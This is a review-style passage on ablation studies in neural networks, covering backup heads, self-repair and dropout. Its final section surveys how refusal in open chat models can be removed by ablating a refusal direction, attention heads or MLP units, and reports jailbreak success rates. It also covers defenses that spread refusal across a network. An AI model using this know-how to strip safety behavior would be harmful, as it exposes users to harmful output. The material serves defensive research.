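Large ablations can exaggerate a circuit's contribution in a different way. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the 26 heads of the name circuit, the margin fell by 4.75, but when they corrupted all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit works, and corrupting them alone lowers the margin by 1.44. Once the circuit is corrupted, they push toward the wrong name, so corrupting them as well raises the margin by 1.08. The 4.75 drop therefore includes harm done by heads outside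 the circuit.

### Removing several components at once

Joint ablation is the most direct test for a backup. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers to sort numbers and looked at components with large gradients but little effect when ablated. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8. The fourteenfold excess Ye reports compares the joint loss with the average loss for one component, not with the sum of the single losses. Ye put 35 heads in this class across the ten networks, or about 3.5 per network. If the joint ablations removed about that many from each network, the single losses would sum to around 11 points, and the excess would be roughly fourfold. The joint loss also varied widely, from 10 to 73 points.

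The measure itself can produce part of such an excess. Suppose two components each add 0.5 to an output of 1. Removing either one gives a squared error of 0.25, and removing both gives 1, so they look partly redundant even though neither can replace the other. Accuracy can mislead in the same way, because an answer may stay correct until the damage passes a threshold. Interactions are easiest to interpret on a scale where independent contributions add up, such as the margin in the name task.

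Joint ablation takes little compute if researchers already know which components to remove. Without a hypothesis, they have to search through combinations, and GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads can be combined into 10,296 pairs or about 3.8 trillion groups of eight.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, avoid this search by starting from a set of components that the researcher already considers important. The method has four steps:

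1. Ablate each remaining component in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the whole primary set.
3. Ablate each remaining component again, and measure the change relative to the model without the primary set.
4. Subtract the first effect from the second and rank the components by how much their effect grew.

Subtracting matters because some components are important with or without the primary set. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal was much less accurate.

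Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based on a component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can always find a backup. Suppose the output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the primary path works and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the backup's activation. When q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup changes nothing and its gradient, 1 − q, is zero, as for a component with no connection to the output. When the primary path fails, the output equals b. Removing the whole primary set also reveals backups that take over only when every member is gone, which tests on pairs would miss.

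In the name task, removing the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues then tested whether their ranking recovered the eight backup heads on Wang and colleagues' list. Their score was the probability that a listed backup ranks above another head. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Best score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
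| Growth in effect | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect after removing the wrong three heads | 0.40 |

The wrong sets did similar damage to the model, so the method's results depend on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage. A score of 0.941 still leaves errors near the top of the list, because only eight of the 141 candidates are backups. Average precision, which is more sensitive to those errors, was 0.557, against 0.098 for a score computed on the intact model. The researchers also removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs to keep them from taking over. This lowered the margin by another 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead.

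The method needs two ablations per candidate and no gradients. On one GPU with 48 prompts, it took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence for it is much weaker outside the name task. Its ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests across four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

The list of backups is also uncertain. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, using values from prompts with other names. These three seem to contribute all the time, so a different replacement value might produce a different list. The method also needs a primary set to start from, and a search based on single ablations may miss a strong component that has good backups. Restoring components in a corrupted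 run is a better way to find one.

### Methods built for OR arrangements

Many studies look for the smallest set of connections that reproduces a behavior. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show that this approach leaves out backup connections. The smallest faithful circuit needs every connection into an AND gate but only one into each OR gate, and the search order can affect which one it keeps.

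One method runs noising and denoising searches side by side and sorts connections by which search finds them. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR, and one found by both is additive. This roughly doubles the work but avoids testing combinations. Both searches must keep about the same number of connections, or additive ones will be misclassified.

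To check the labels on the name task, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection made little difference. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive connections did clearly more damage than removing one. On three tasks, removing a circuit found by the combined search hurt GPT-2 small more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone. But the combined circuits reproduced the model's behavior no better than the noising-only circuits, as one would expect if the extra connections are spares. Because the method relies on denoising, it can miss backups that do little in a clean run.

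Another option is to delete the circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that represent whether something is alive, and found almost nothing the second time in any of four models. It concludes that there was no strong, compact backup, but does not rule out one that is spread over many connections or appears with a different objective or dataset. Other searches do find alternatives. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that, for some predictions, a model has more than one set of components that can carry the answer alone.

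### Why training noise weakens a null result

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that redundancy is so common in neural networks that interventions on single components systematically miss causes. How often this happens should depend partly on training. Suppose half of a network's components matter for a task, and ablating one has no effect only if it is unused or has a complete backup. If 10 percent of the components that matter have complete backups, 91 percent of the null results come from unused components. If 80 percent have backups, the figure is 56 percent. If they all do, it is 50 percent, the same as the share of unused components in the network, so the ablations give no information about which components matter.

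When a training method encourages more copies of the same information, an ablation that has no effect is weaker evidence that the removed component is unimportant. In the small networks that Gutknecht and colleagues trained with dropout, removing a single unit did almost no harm, even in layers whose units were collectively necessary. Dropout can also make a component's contribution harder to detect without creating a backup for it. If dropout spreads a signal evenly over 20 units, removing one changes the output by 5 percent and produces a squared error only 0.25 percent as large as removing all 20.

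Comparing ablation results between models is risky. If single ablations do less damage in a model trained with dropout, its components may be less important or better backed up. Additive noise doesn't call for the same caution when a network can overcome it by making its activations larger. For current language models, many of which were probably trained without dropout, the training recipe is a weak guide to redundancy, so researchers have to test for backups directly.

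### What an ablation study should report

A reader can tell an unused component from a backed-up one only if the study reports more than one kind of test.

| Role of the component | Corrupting it alone | Restoring it alone | Removing it after its suspected partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Active copy | Little effect | Large effect | Large effect |
| Quiet backup | Little effect | Little effect | Large effect |
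| Needs a partner | Large effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Independent contributor | Some effect | Same effect | Same effect |

An ablation study should state the replacement value and the inputs it came from, and repeat the main result with a second value. *Through the Looking Glass* did this and found that a typical prediction needed 16 components with zeros in the background and 18 with more realistic values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also repeated its main zero-ablation experiments with means instead of zeros.

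Ablations of random components show how much damage removing any component would do. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) compared its chosen components with 200 random ones, and also checked that ablation didn't greatly raise the perplexity of the model's stories. A perplexity check helps separate the loss of one ability from general disruption. If a study removes a group of components, the random groups should be the same size.

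The most useful detail to report with a null result is how thoroughly the researchers searched for a backup, including which components they removed together, how large the groups were and which kinds of backup the method could have detected. A component that has no effect when removed alone can be called unused only if removing it still has no effect once its likely backups are gone. The report should also include the dropout rate and any noise in training, since they affect how likely such backups are.

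## Self-repair after ablation and whether dropout causes it

A network can keep working after an ablation because it has a passive copy, a component whose unchanged output supplies enough of the missing information by itself. It can also keep working through self-repair, in which other components change their outputs and offset part of the loss. The final answer may be the same in both cases, so researchers have to compare the remaining components' outputs before and after the ablation to tell the two apart.

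They usually compare direct effects. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and each logit is approximately a sum of contributions from the components that write to the residual stream. A component's direct effect is its own term in that sum. Ablating the component removes the term and may also change the terms of later components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

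self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated component's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The table applies the formula to an example with two components, where component A adds 1 to the logit.

| The other component | Its contribution before | Its contribution after removing A | Logit before | Logit after | Self-repair |
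|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive copy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opponent of A | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

The passive copy scores zero because its contribution doesn't change, even if the remaining logit of 1 is enough for the right answer. The opponent, an example from Rushing and Nanda, subtracts 70 percent of what A adds, so it stops subtracting when A is removed. The formula counts this as self-repair, although the logit ends at zero and nothing has replaced A. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the model has recovered the lost information.

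### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found self-repair while checking whether they had missed any duplicate components in their circuit for the name task. They ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 Small at once, replacing their outputs with averages from prompts with other names. The margin between the correct and the wrong name fell by only 5 percent. After the ablation, other heads had large direct effects on the output, and they called the eight strongest backup name movers.

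These eight heads played different roles in the intact model. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the first mention of the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

The model also has two negative name movers, which lower the score of the correct name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in this task to these two heads. They suppress a name that earlier heads have promoted, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are ablated. The backup heads, by contrast, have no large negative effect in the intact model and start adding to the correct name's score after the ablation.

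Gong and colleagues measured how much the backup heads change. Together, the eight heads already added 0.57 to the margin with the name movers intact, and they added 1.68 with the name movers removed. Their contribution grew step by step as the researchers removed more name movers. Holding the backups at their original outputs after the ablation lowered the margin by 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 they had gained, possibly because other heads adjusted in turn.

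Wang and colleagues hypothesized that dropout caused the backups, because it trains a model to keep working when parts of it fail. They didn't test this and called for more work. They noted that gradient descent is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but parts that do different things across all the training data can look redundant on one narrow task. This could explain some of the backups without dropout.

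### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model trained without dropout or any method that randomly skips layers. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one whole layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts.

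In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the model's preferred answer. This was named the Hydra effect. Some MLP layers had been lowering the preferred answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The MLP layers' share of the compensation increased with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of it. At that layer, a linear fit between the lost direct effect and the compensation explained 92 percent of the variance.

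The Chinchilla model repairs itself despite being trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout may still have produced the backup heads in GPT-2, which was trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, and it might have made self-repair in the Chinchilla model stronger had it been used. The two experiments also ablated different kinds of component on different tasks, so comparing the 70 percent in one with the 5 percent drop in the other doesn't show which model repairs itself better.

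Self-repair is puzzling in models trained without dropout, because they seem to use parameters to compensate for damage that never happens in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, which would act as a natural form of dropout. They offer no evidence for this and say it needs further research.

### How complete self-repair is

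Tests on facts and names are narrow, so Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text. They used resample ablation on individual attention heads in several model families, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. A typical head matters on few tokens, so they averaged over the 2 percent of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the correct token's logit, though by less than the head's direct effect. Researchers can still use ablation to identify the most important heads, because their effects are so much larger than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair, but borderline heads are harder to classify.

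The amount of repair also varied widely from token to token. It was almost zero on some tokens, and on others it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect barely predicted the effect of ablating them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### Normalization and opposing units

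Part of the measured repair comes from the normalization step before a transformer computes its logits, not from any change in later heads or MLP layers. This step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. An ablation usually makes the stream smaller, because components that favor the same token tend to write in similar directions. Normalization then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains.

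Let *g* be the size of the stream before the ablation divided by its size afterward. If nothing else changes, then

change in logit = (*g* − 1) × original logit + *g* × change in direct effect.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and *g* is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The self-repair is therefore 0.19, which means a 2 percent change in the size of the stream offsets 38 percent of the head's direct effect.

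For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, *g* was above 1 on 91 percent of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100 percent to avoid extreme values.

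Normalization matters less for the backup heads in the name task. When Gong and colleagues repeated their test with the normalization factors held fixed, these heads kept about 80 percent of their growth.

Rushing and Nanda also traced repair to individual MLP units that lower the logit of the token a head promotes, and lower it less when the head is ablated. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 units in the last MLP layer offset at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of the cases they examined. This figure is easy to misread because they picked the most helpful unit separately for each token, and many other units made small changes that partly canceled out.

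The most helpful units also differed from one context to another, so the layer doesn't seem to have a few units that always do the repairing. In Pythia-160M, no unit ranked among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

Rushing and Nanda suggest a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds an estimate of the output and each layer reduces the remaining error. Suppose an early layer adds a signal to the stream that a name should be copied. The first head that can copy the name does so and removes the signal. Ablating that head leaves the signal in the stream, and a later head responds to it.

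As evidence, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. The backups also copy names in some ordinary text without any ablation. But the heads that look up the previous token or continue a repeated sequence seem to lack this kind of repair, so the hypothesis may apply only to some tasks.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair comes from connections that are already active in the intact model. To test this, they varied the ablated signal in steps. An ordinary ablation compares the model only with and without the component, so it can't distinguish a later component that switches on suddenly from one that responds gradually.

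They asked four models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. Suppose a unit has activation *a* on the statement the model is reading and *a*′ on its partner, and let *m* be the midpoint between them. Setting the unit to a value *v* gives a dose of

λ = 2(*v* − *m*)/(*a* − *a*′).

Here λ stands for the dose, not the dropout ratio. A dose of 1 leaves the unit at its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the unit the value it has on the partner statement. The table shows the doses that ordinary ablations correspond to for a unit with activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner.

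| What replaces the activation on the true statement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 3 | 1 |
| Mean over equal numbers of true and false statements | 2 | 0 |
| Value from the false partner | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Zero ablation here produces a stronger "false" signal than the false statement itself, rather than just removing the signal. The dose can also be extreme when a pair's two activations are close together. For the earlier unit, with activations of 5.0 and 5.2 and a dataset mean of 4.5, the dose on the true statement is 6 under mean ablation and 51 under zero ablation.

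Resample ablation from a balanced set gives a dose near 1 or near −1, depending on whether the sampled statement is true or false, so some draws change almost nothing and others reverse the signal. This may explain some of the variability that Rushing and Nanda found, though they resampled from general text, where the doses would follow a different pattern.

### The dose law

In each model, Ahmad and colleagues first identified a core of one or two MLP units that accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict. They then set the core to a chosen dose and measured the contribution of a later direction, meaning an MLP unit or a part of a layer's output that always writes along the same vector. To do this, they replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement at the same dose and recorded how far the margin for the correct verdict fell.

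If E is this contribution, the proposed law for doses between −1 and 1 is

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The constant "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope γ measures how strongly the direction's contribution depends on the core. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on part of the core's signal and so contributes less as that signal weakens. The next table gives the fitted lines for three units.

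| Unit | own | γ | E at dose 1 | E at dose 0 | E at dose −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, layer 31, unit 8773 | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| Mistral, layer 24, unit 4907 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Qwen, layer 27, unit 15192 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The Mistral unit in layer 31 lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model but by only 0.39 at dose 0, where the core's signal is removed. An ablation study would count the 0.40 difference as repair. The dose measurements instead show that half of the unit's opposition to the correct verdict came from the core's signal and disappears with it. The Qwen unit is a relay, and its contribution falls by a quarter when the core's signal is removed.

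The Mistral unit in layer 24 also counts as a counterweight because its slope is negative. But it behaves like a backup, contributing almost nothing in the intact model and supporting the correct verdict when the core fails. A negative slope alone therefore doesn't distinguish opponents from backups. The shape of the line can show whether a component responds gradually or only after the signal falls below some threshold.

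### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. In the last column of this table, 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means a prediction no better than the average.

| Model | Directions tested | Reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
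| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| All four | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | |

The 68 directions passed a test for a nonzero slope, which doesn't establish that the response is a straight line. The evidence for straightness comes from the held-out doses, which lie between the fitted ones. At those doses, joining neighboring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the law's squared error, and a slightly curved line gave about a sixth. The response is therefore smooth and nearly straight, with a slight but real curve. Beyond a dose of −1 it levels off, and most directions no longer follow the line.

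The proportion of counterweights depends on how the researchers chose the directions. They selected each direction from the model's weights because its output raises or lowers the scores of words for truth and falsity. A random sample of directions might contain far fewer counterweights.

The better a direction's input weights align with what the core writes, the steeper its slope tends to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The alignment doesn't predict the slope's sign, so researchers still need an intervention to tell a counterweight from a relay. The models respond the same way before instruction tuning, which suggests that the connections form in pretraining.

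Ahmad and colleagues checked three directions in three models and found that normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the change. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30 percent, because a dose replaces the core's activation with another value, which can enlarge the residual stream, whereas a deletion usually shrinks it.

The researchers then tested the law on the name task in GPT-2 Small, using two of the three name movers as the core. Of the ten later-layer heads in the known circuit, seven followed the law, all as counterweights. One of the negative name movers had the steepest slope, −0.89, followed by a backup head at −0.13.

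Two of the other three heads had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The third, the other negative name mover, had a strongly curved response, apparently because it received much of the core's signal through the first negative name mover. When Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the first negative name mover, the response became nearly straight.

This is good evidence that many components respond in proportion to a missing signal, but it covers only one kind of verdict in four models and one name task in a fifth, each measured at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out a component that is inactive in the intact model and switches on only after an ablation. The steady growth in Gong and colleagues' backup heads makes a sudden switch less likely for those heads as a group, but an individual head could still switch on at a threshold.

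### Compensation when nerve cells die

Neuroscientists have proposed a similar explanation for how brains keep working when cells die. In the model of Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, a group of nerve cells represents a signal *x*, and a later area reads a weighted sum of their firing rates as its estimate of *x*. The best firing rates minimize

(*x* − estimate)² + β × cost,

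where the cost grows with the squared firing rates and β is small.

In the simplest case, two cells represent a signal of 300 and the estimate is the sum of their rates. Equal rates are most efficient, so each cell fires 150 times a second (150 Hz). If one dies and the other stays at 150 Hz, the estimate falls to 150. To keep the estimate at 300, the surviving cell has to double its rate to 300 Hz.

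The surviving cell can compensate for the lost one without any change in its connections. Both cells receive the signal as excitation, and each spike from either cell inhibits both. A cell's voltage therefore follows the remaining error, and the cell fires when that error gets large enough. The two cells take turns correcting it. When one dies, its inhibition disappears, so the survivor reaches its firing threshold twice as often.

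The cost term makes the compensation slightly incomplete. If β is 0.01 and the cost is the sum of the squared rates, the best estimate is 298.5 with two cells and 297.0 with one.

In a larger simulation, the estimate stayed accurate after the researchers silenced 75 percent of the 80 excitatory cells. The limit on how much loss a network can compensate for, which Barrett and colleagues call the recovery boundary, depends on which cells are lost as well as how many. Another network used 32 cells to represent two signals, each of which could be positive or negative. It tolerated the loss of a quarter of its cells, but after losing half, it temporarily failed to represent one of the signals, because the cells with negative weights for that signal were gone and firing rates can't go below zero. The network could withstand much larger losses when the researchers chose the cells at random.

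Ignoring the small cost term, the surviving cell's rate is 300 minus the other cell's rate, both before and after the loss, so it behaves like a counterweight with a slope of −1. The comparison with a transformer is only an analogy, though. Barrett and colleagues derived their network's connections from the goal of keeping the error small, and its cells correct one another continuously over time. A transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers, and nobody designed its counterweights to preserve a signal. Releasing an opponent may also restore nothing, as in the example where the logit falls from 0.3 to 0.

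### Whether dropout makes self-repair stronger

Dropout could still encourage counterweights. Suppose component A should contribute 1 and training uses a dropout rate of 0.5, so A contributes either 0 or 2. A later component with its own information about the right value can correct half the error by adding 0.5 when A contributes 0 and subtracting 0.5 when A contributes 2. The total is then 0.5 or 1.5. Ignoring dropout in the later component, this reduces the variance from 1 to 0.25, so training with dropout directly favors the correction.

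But the same correction is useful without dropout whenever A's output is too large or too small on ordinary inputs. This fits the iterative inference hypothesis, and it would explain why self-repair also appears in models trained without dropout, such as Chinchilla. Dropout would then strengthen an existing tendency, though how much is an open question.

Testing whether dropout causes self-repair requires models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have measured self-repair in such models. In the closest comparison, *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) deleted individual blocks of layers from residual image networks. Each block in these networks adds its output to a running sum, as in a transformer.

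Veit and colleagues found that deleting almost any one of the 54 blocks in their main residual network made no noticeable difference to its accuracy, although they hadn't dropped layers during training. Deleting any layer from VGG, an older design without skip connections, reduced accuracy to chance. They also trained a residual network with stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen blocks at each training step. This network was only slightly more robust to deletion, mainly because it depended less on the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution.

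Architecture therefore mattered much more than layer dropping in this experiment. But Veit and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether the remaining blocks changed their outputs, so their networks may have relied on passive redundancy. There was also little room for improvement, since the ordinary network already tolerated most deletions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion test in transformers and found that only the first layer was crucial. That experiment doesn't separate self-repair from passive redundancy either.

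Liu and colleagues pretrained models with and without dropout, which are better suited to testing whether dropout causes self-repair. They didn't measure self-repair, but other researchers could run the name task on both versions of the Pythia models, provided both versions can do it.

A fair test of whether dropout causes self-repair would compare heads with similar direct effects, because dropout may spread a task over more heads and make each one less important. It would also hold normalization fixed and use several training runs, since self-repair varies a lot. The test would also need to record passive copies separately from self-repair, because if dropout mainly produces passive copies, a model trained with it could lose less accuracy after an ablation without showing more self-repair.

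## Spreading refusal and other safety behavior across a network

Backup components make a network harder to study, but they also keep it working after damage. Some researchers now try to build them into the parts of a chatbot that make it refuse harmful requests. Anyone who downloads an open model can switch off parts of it, and if refusal depends on only a few parts, switching those off can stop the model from refusing while leaving its other abilities intact.

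### How concentrated refusal is

The best-known evidence comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which identified a refusal direction in the residual stream of open chat models. Adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) repeated the removal test on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models gave harmful answers to at most 2.5 percent of 200 harmful prompts when intact, and to 60 to 92 percent with the direction removed.

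Refusal also involves other features, but they weren't enough to preserve it. In the ablation tables' terms, refusal in these models looks more like an AND than an OR. Coalson and Hong call such a model fail-open because it answers harmful requests when one part of the safeguard fails, whereas a fail-closed model would keep refusing.

Refusal also depends heavily on a small share of the attention heads. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by how much they write along the refusal direction, then switched off the top ones. In one example, Llama-3-8B gave detailed harmful answers with 50 of its 1,024 heads switched off. In Llama-2, some heads ranked near the top for all 50 harmful prompts. The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas an earlier study had found them mainly in early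 layers, so which heads count as important depends on the method. Switching off many heads also does other damage. With 200 off, 46 percent of one Qwen model's replies were vague statements that it wasn't sure what the user meant.

In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) weakened refusal in Qwen2.5-7B past a preset threshold by removing 183 of the model's roughly 530,000 MLP units.

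This concentration matters even if an attacker can only write prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusal training. Coalson and Hong tested six kinds of jailbreak, and all reduced activity along the refusal direction, by up to 83 percent. Huang and colleagues found that jailbreaks also reduced the combined influence of the eight most important heads. Spreading refusal more widely might therefore protect against both jailbreaks and pruning.

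### Dropping whole attention heads

Attention Head-level Dropout, a defense by Huang and colleagues, fine-tunes a finished chat model on ordinary instructions and safety examples. The safety examples are 256 harmful instructions with the model's own responses. On these, training drops each attention head with probability 0.5 and doubles the outputs of the remaining heads. It drops no heads on ordinary instructions, so it pushes only safety behavior to spread across heads. The dropout rate is high because lower rates, of 0.1 or 0.3, could lead to overfitting and worse general performance.

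After this training, harmful answers increased much more gradually as the researchers removed heads. Before the training, four jailbreak methods succeeded on 38 to 100 percent of prompts across four models. Afterward, they succeeded on at most 2 percent in three of the models and on up to 21 percent in Qwen-2. Benchmark scores mostly changed by less than two points, and the models refused harmless requests about as often as before.

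These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from dropout. The main comparison is with the original models, not with models fine-tuned on the same examples without dropout. Further training on refusals could by itself make a model more robust.

### Silencing the units that matter most

Distributed Safety Alignment, a method from Xie and colleagues, first estimates how much each MLP unit supports refusal. It then turns off the top 8,000 units throughout training and applies dropout at a rate of 0.15 to the rest. The model has to learn to refuse without the units it relied on most, and dropout is meant to keep refusal from depending on another small set. All units are active again after training.

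The main test removed the 3,700 or so units most involved in refusal, chosen separately for each model. After this pruning, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 279 of 313 harmful prompts. The count was 245 for the version with ordinary safety training, 183 with SafeNeuron (an earlier defense), and 9 with Distributed Safety Alignment.

General ability didn't decline. Accuracy on a math benchmark rose from 73.6 to 80.7 percent, and was 81.8 percent after the pruning. The share of harmless requests that the model refused rose only from 4.0 to 4.8 percent.

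SafeNeuron freezes the weights of the units it identifies as important for refusal and trains the rest of the network, so that other units also learn to produce refusals. But the frozen units still contribute to the model's output during training, so the model can keep relying on them. This may be why freezing the units helped less than silencing them.

*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also silences a chosen set of units, but without random dropout. It trains the model to refuse harmful prompts with those units off. On harmless prompts, all units stay on, and a penalty keeps the model's answers close to those of the original. Across ten models, the number of harmful responses after pruning, out of 313, fell from a range of 80 to 279 to a range of 1 to 44.

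*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) silences the 5 percent of units in each layer that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, and reselects them every 200 training steps. As refusal spreads to new units, the method targets those too. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced harmful responses under a pruning attack from 89 to 4 percent.

### Targeted silencing or random dropout?

Xie and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with only one of their two disturbances, and one version with neither. After pruning, these gave between 21 and 38 harmful responses, compared with 9 for the full method. The full method reduced harmful responses by 270, so plain fine-tuning accounts for at least 241 of that reduction. The two disturbances together removed at least 12 more, but a difference that small could change with another training run.

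This makes the comparison with 245 for ordinary safety training misleading. Ying and colleagues took the figures of 245 and 183 from the SafeNeuron paper, so the competing methods probably used a different training setup. Most of the gap between 245 and 9 seems to come from that difference, since the plain fine-tuning, like ordinary safety training, had no silencing or dropout.

Ying and colleagues' own test gives much clearer evidence for targeting. They compared training with no units silenced, with a random set silenced, and with an equally large set of the units most associated with harmful prompts silenced. The table gives the number of harmful responses, out of 313, after pruning.

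| Units silenced in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 225 | 120 |
| Random set | 209 | 217 | 103 |
| Targeted set | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Silencing random units hardly helped, but this didn't test dropout. The random set held at most about 1 percent of the MLP units, whereas dropout at a rate of 0.15 removes 15 percent.

After plain fine-tuning, one of Ying and colleagues' models still gave 220 harmful responses, while Xie and colleagues' model gave at most 38. Xie and colleagues' fine-tuning probably changed the model far more, because they used a learning rate 20 times as high and more than three times as many harmful prompts.

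Gao and colleagues' component tests are harder to interpret. Refusal training alone left harmful responses at 71 percent, and adding the silencing left them at 78 percent. They fell to 4 percent only with the addition of a penalty that keeps the model's output similar whether or not the units are silenced. Silencing worked in Mask2Shield without such a penalty on harmful prompts, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to tell why. Gao and colleagues also showed that updating the set of silenced units matters, since choosing it once at the start left harmful responses at 29 percent.

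Targeted silencing should work better than a low dropout rate because it can disable refusal far more often during training. Suppose refusal depends on ten equally important units and fails if more than half are missing. At a dropout rate of 0.15, six or more drop out together only about once in 700 tries, so the network gets almost no training on that failure. At the rate of 0.5 that Huang and colleagues used for heads, it happens 38 percent of the time. Targeted silencing can remove all ten units on every harmful example.

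Dropout still favors an even spread, because the variance it adds is smallest when many units contribute equally. Xie and colleagues apply this argument to refusal. If unit *i* contributes cᵢ to the refusal signal, then removing any K units reduces the signal by at most

√(K Σcᵢ²).

If 100 units each contribute 1/100 of the signal, the sum of the squared contributions is 0.01, so removing ten units can reduce the signal by at most 32 percent. The actual reduction is 10 percent, so the bound is loose, but it holds whichever ten units an attacker picks.

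Distributed Safety Alignment drops a separately chosen set of units at each token, so a unit missing at one token may be present at the next, and attention can carry its information forward. Pruning is a harder test because it removes the unit at every token. Attention Head-level Dropout also drops the same heads at every token within a training step.

### Many units can share one direction

The bound is in terms of units, but an attacker can also remove a direction. Suppose 100 units each write 1/100 of a refusal signal along the same direction in the residual stream. Removing ten units leaves 90 percent of the signal, but removing the direction eliminates all of it. The table compares this arrangement with two that use perpendicular directions. In both, a later layer adds equal contributions from every direction.

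| Arrangement | Signal left after losing ten units | Signal left after losing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units, all writing along one direction | 90% | 0% |
| 10 units, each with its own direction | 0% | 90% |
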